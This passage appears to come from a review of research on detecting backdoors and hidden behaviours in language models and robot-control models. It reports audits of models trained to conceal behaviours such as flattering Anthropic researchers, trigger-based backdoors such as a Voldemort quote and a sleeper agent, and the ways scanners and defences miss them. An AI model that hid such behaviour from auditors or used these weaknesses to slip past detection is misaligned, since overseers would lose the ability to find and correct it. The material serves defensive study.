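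Human auditors are hard to recruit and cannot repeat a search once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. In each run, the agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each set of tools.

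With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied opening passages, which the audited model then continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the models' activations helped less. One of them, meant to make the models more honest, reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

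Some behaviours, such as flattery, were obvious in ordinary conversation, but others depended on who the user was. One group of models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely noticed this until it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation. The model then invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and with this clue the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of these models.

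The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. On the hardest type, the average across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker would have strong reason to choose the hardest type. The ten guesses also make the results look better than they would in a real audit, and because every model had a hidden behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. But Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of December 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of the tools.

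### Scanning a model for backdoors

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that Microsoft developed to find backdoors in models whose weights are available. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of memorised text and tries pieces of them as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the request and makes the reply almost completely predictable. Microsoft also found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, so the scanner does not have to reconstruct the trigger exactly.

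Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. In six other models, the trigger led to insecure program code, which differs each time, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. Microsoft tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner cannot check a model that runs only on its developer's computers, and it may miss triggers that someone inserted to identify a model as theirs. Microsoft has not tried it on models that process images, which would include those that control robots.

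The absence of false alarms on 13 clean models is weak evidence that the scanner rarely raises them. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Even a much lower rate is a problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 10,000 has a backdoor and the scanner flags 1% of clean models. Among a million models, it would find 88 of the 100 backdoors and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Some published false-alarm rates are much higher than 1%. *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks add-ons for image-generating models, detects 96.55% of the backdoored ones but also flags 10.95% of the clean ones.

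The false alarm rate also depends on which clean models the researchers choose. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that examines how further training has changed a model's weights. It flagged every backdoored model, but also two of six clean models, which had learned in smaller steps than the others. Correcting for the size of the weight changes removed the false alarms, and the detector still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. The problem appeared only in tests outside the detector's original training recipe. For one family of models, the alarm threshold is still based on a single clean model.

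Reese and colleagues describe another cause of false alarms. A clean model can learn a shortcut by itself, such as associating cows with grass, and then react to a pattern much as a backdoored model reacts to its trigger. Such an alarm can still be useful to a vehicle maker, because someone could exploit the shortcut too.

Microsoft's scanner depends on memorised text, which a backdoored model may lack. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. Their method trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary requests. Those requests almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns only the normal behaviour. The researchers then give both models 518 groups of ten requests and rank the groups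 by how much the two models' activations differ.

One of the eight backdoored models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of the 518 groups of requests, the one that concerned Harry Potter without expressing an obsession ranked first, so an auditor would have had a strong hint without ever using the trigger. The ranking was better than chance for all eight models. It was weakest for a reconstruction of a sleeper agent, which scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and random order gives about 0.17. That model's trigger was an arbitrary marker, which has no related topics that could reveal it.

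The researchers' attempts to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method succeeded less than half the time. That is promising, but they tried this with only one backdoor. The method produces a ranking for a person to interpret, not a verdict, so it has no false alarm rate to compare with those of the other methods. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

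Detectors can also overfit to the examples used to develop them. In TrojAI, the organisers tested each team's detector on models the team had never seen, and four teams reached a perfect AUC on language models. When the organisers tested the same detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the AUC fell to roughly chance in the worst case. An earlier round with question-answering models showed only a small drop, so less reliable backdoors are not always much harder to find. Such backdoors matter for fleets because one that fails half the time could still affect half the vehicles.

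An auditor who knows what a model's hidden behaviour is may still struggle to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tested methods for an auditor who knows the harmful action and wants to find what triggers it, such as a particular year. The methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Models that control robots

Some robots use a single model to turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, studied two backdoors that other groups had developed for such models, each triggered by an object or pattern in the camera image. In simulation, each altered model made 500 attempts at each of four sets of tasks. The models succeeded in 92.6% to 98.6% of attempts without the trigger and in none with it. One of the backdoors survived further training on clean data, so it could remain when a robot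 maker adapts a downloaded model to its own machines.

The researchers also tested one of the backdoors in a different model, both in simulation and on a physical robot arm with two cameras. On the physical arm, the trigger was a purple block.

| Tasks | Unaltered model | Altered, no trigger | Altered, with trigger | With trigger and TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, "Spatial" set | 95.8% | 91.2% | 0.2% | 90.8% |
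| Simulated, "Object" set | 98.4% | 96.0% | 0.2% | 90.2% |
| Simulated, "Goal" set | 92.8% | 93.2% | 0.6% | 82.2% |
| Simulated, "LIBERO-10" set | 88.4% | 79.8% | 0.0% | 60.6% |
| Physical, strawberries into a bowl | 26 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Physical, stacking blocks | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

An ordinary performance test would have shown little in most of these cases. The exceptions are the last simulated set and the strawberries, where the altered model did clearly worse even without the trigger. A tester who compared it with the unaltered version could have noticed the difference, but would probably have concluded that the new version was not very good. Rejecting it for that reason would still have stopped the attack.

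With simple defences such as compressing the camera images or adding noise to them, the simulated robots still failed every time the trigger was present. Resetting some of the model's weights had almost no effect on one backdoor and only partly countered the other. Pruning, which removes parts of the model, ruined its normal performance.

TrustVLA, the defence that Fu and colleagues propose, monitors how uncertain the model is about different parts of the image while the robot is running, and compares this with recordings of normal operation. If the pattern is abnormal, the software covers small regions of the image in turn until it finds one whose removal restores the normal pattern. It then fills that region in to match its surroundings and lets the robot continue. If it finds no such region, the robot goes into a safe mode. In the first set of simulations, the software recognised 3,989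 of 4,000 attempts with a trigger and raised no false alarms in 4,000 without one. With the defence running, the trigger reduced the success rate by an average of 7.0% for one backdoor and 2.2% for the other.

The defence needs access to the model's internal calculations and clean recordings from the robot's own surroundings. Fu and colleagues do not claim that it works against attackers who adapt to it, or against triggers outside the camera image. If the trigger is a filter over the whole image, the robot may have to rely on its safe mode, and a vehicle in traffic would then have to find a place to stop. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) report success with a similar defence on several robots, but the two projects share three researchers, so this is not independent confirmation.

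Scanning before release looks more promising for one component of a driving system, the software that locates and labels objects in a camera image. Reese and colleagues tested a scanner called ODSCAN on 594 of these object-detection models, about half of them backdoored. It averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for older methods adapted to the task, and took a few minutes per model, while some of the older methods took about 50 hours. ODSCAN looks for triggers that cover a patch of the image, the kind easiest to stick on a real object.

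### Why these rates do not apply to unknown backdoors

The chance that a model is clean after a scan finds nothing depends on the share of backdoors the scanner catches. Suppose a company put the chance of a backdoor at 1% before the scan, and the scanner never raises a false alarm. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.12%. If it catches only 20% of the backdoors that real attackers use, the chance is still about 0.8%. The experiments support the 88% figure for backdoors that researchers planted, but nobody has a collection of real attackers' backdoors from which to measure how many a scanner would catch.

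There are reasons to expect it to be lower. Haselhorst and colleagues got some of their clearest results on models they had altered themselves, and acknowledge that hidden behaviour may be easier to find in such models than in those of a determined attacker. Sheshadri and colleagues make a similar point about their 56 models, which acquired one narrow behaviour in a brief period of extra training. A behaviour that developed gradually throughout training might leave fewer traces.

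Most of the models were also small. TrojAI covered models only up to about seven billion weights, and AuditBench's main results come from a model with 70 billion. This limits the conclusions about the largest chatbots more than those about robots, whose models often have to run on a small onboard computer.

A company that receives regular updates can keep the previous version, which many auditors don't have. The detector that compares weights needs a model from before the change, and the one that compares activations needs a clean model for its training. The version in the fleet could serve both purposes. But if that version already contained the backdoor, the comparison would show nothing unusual.
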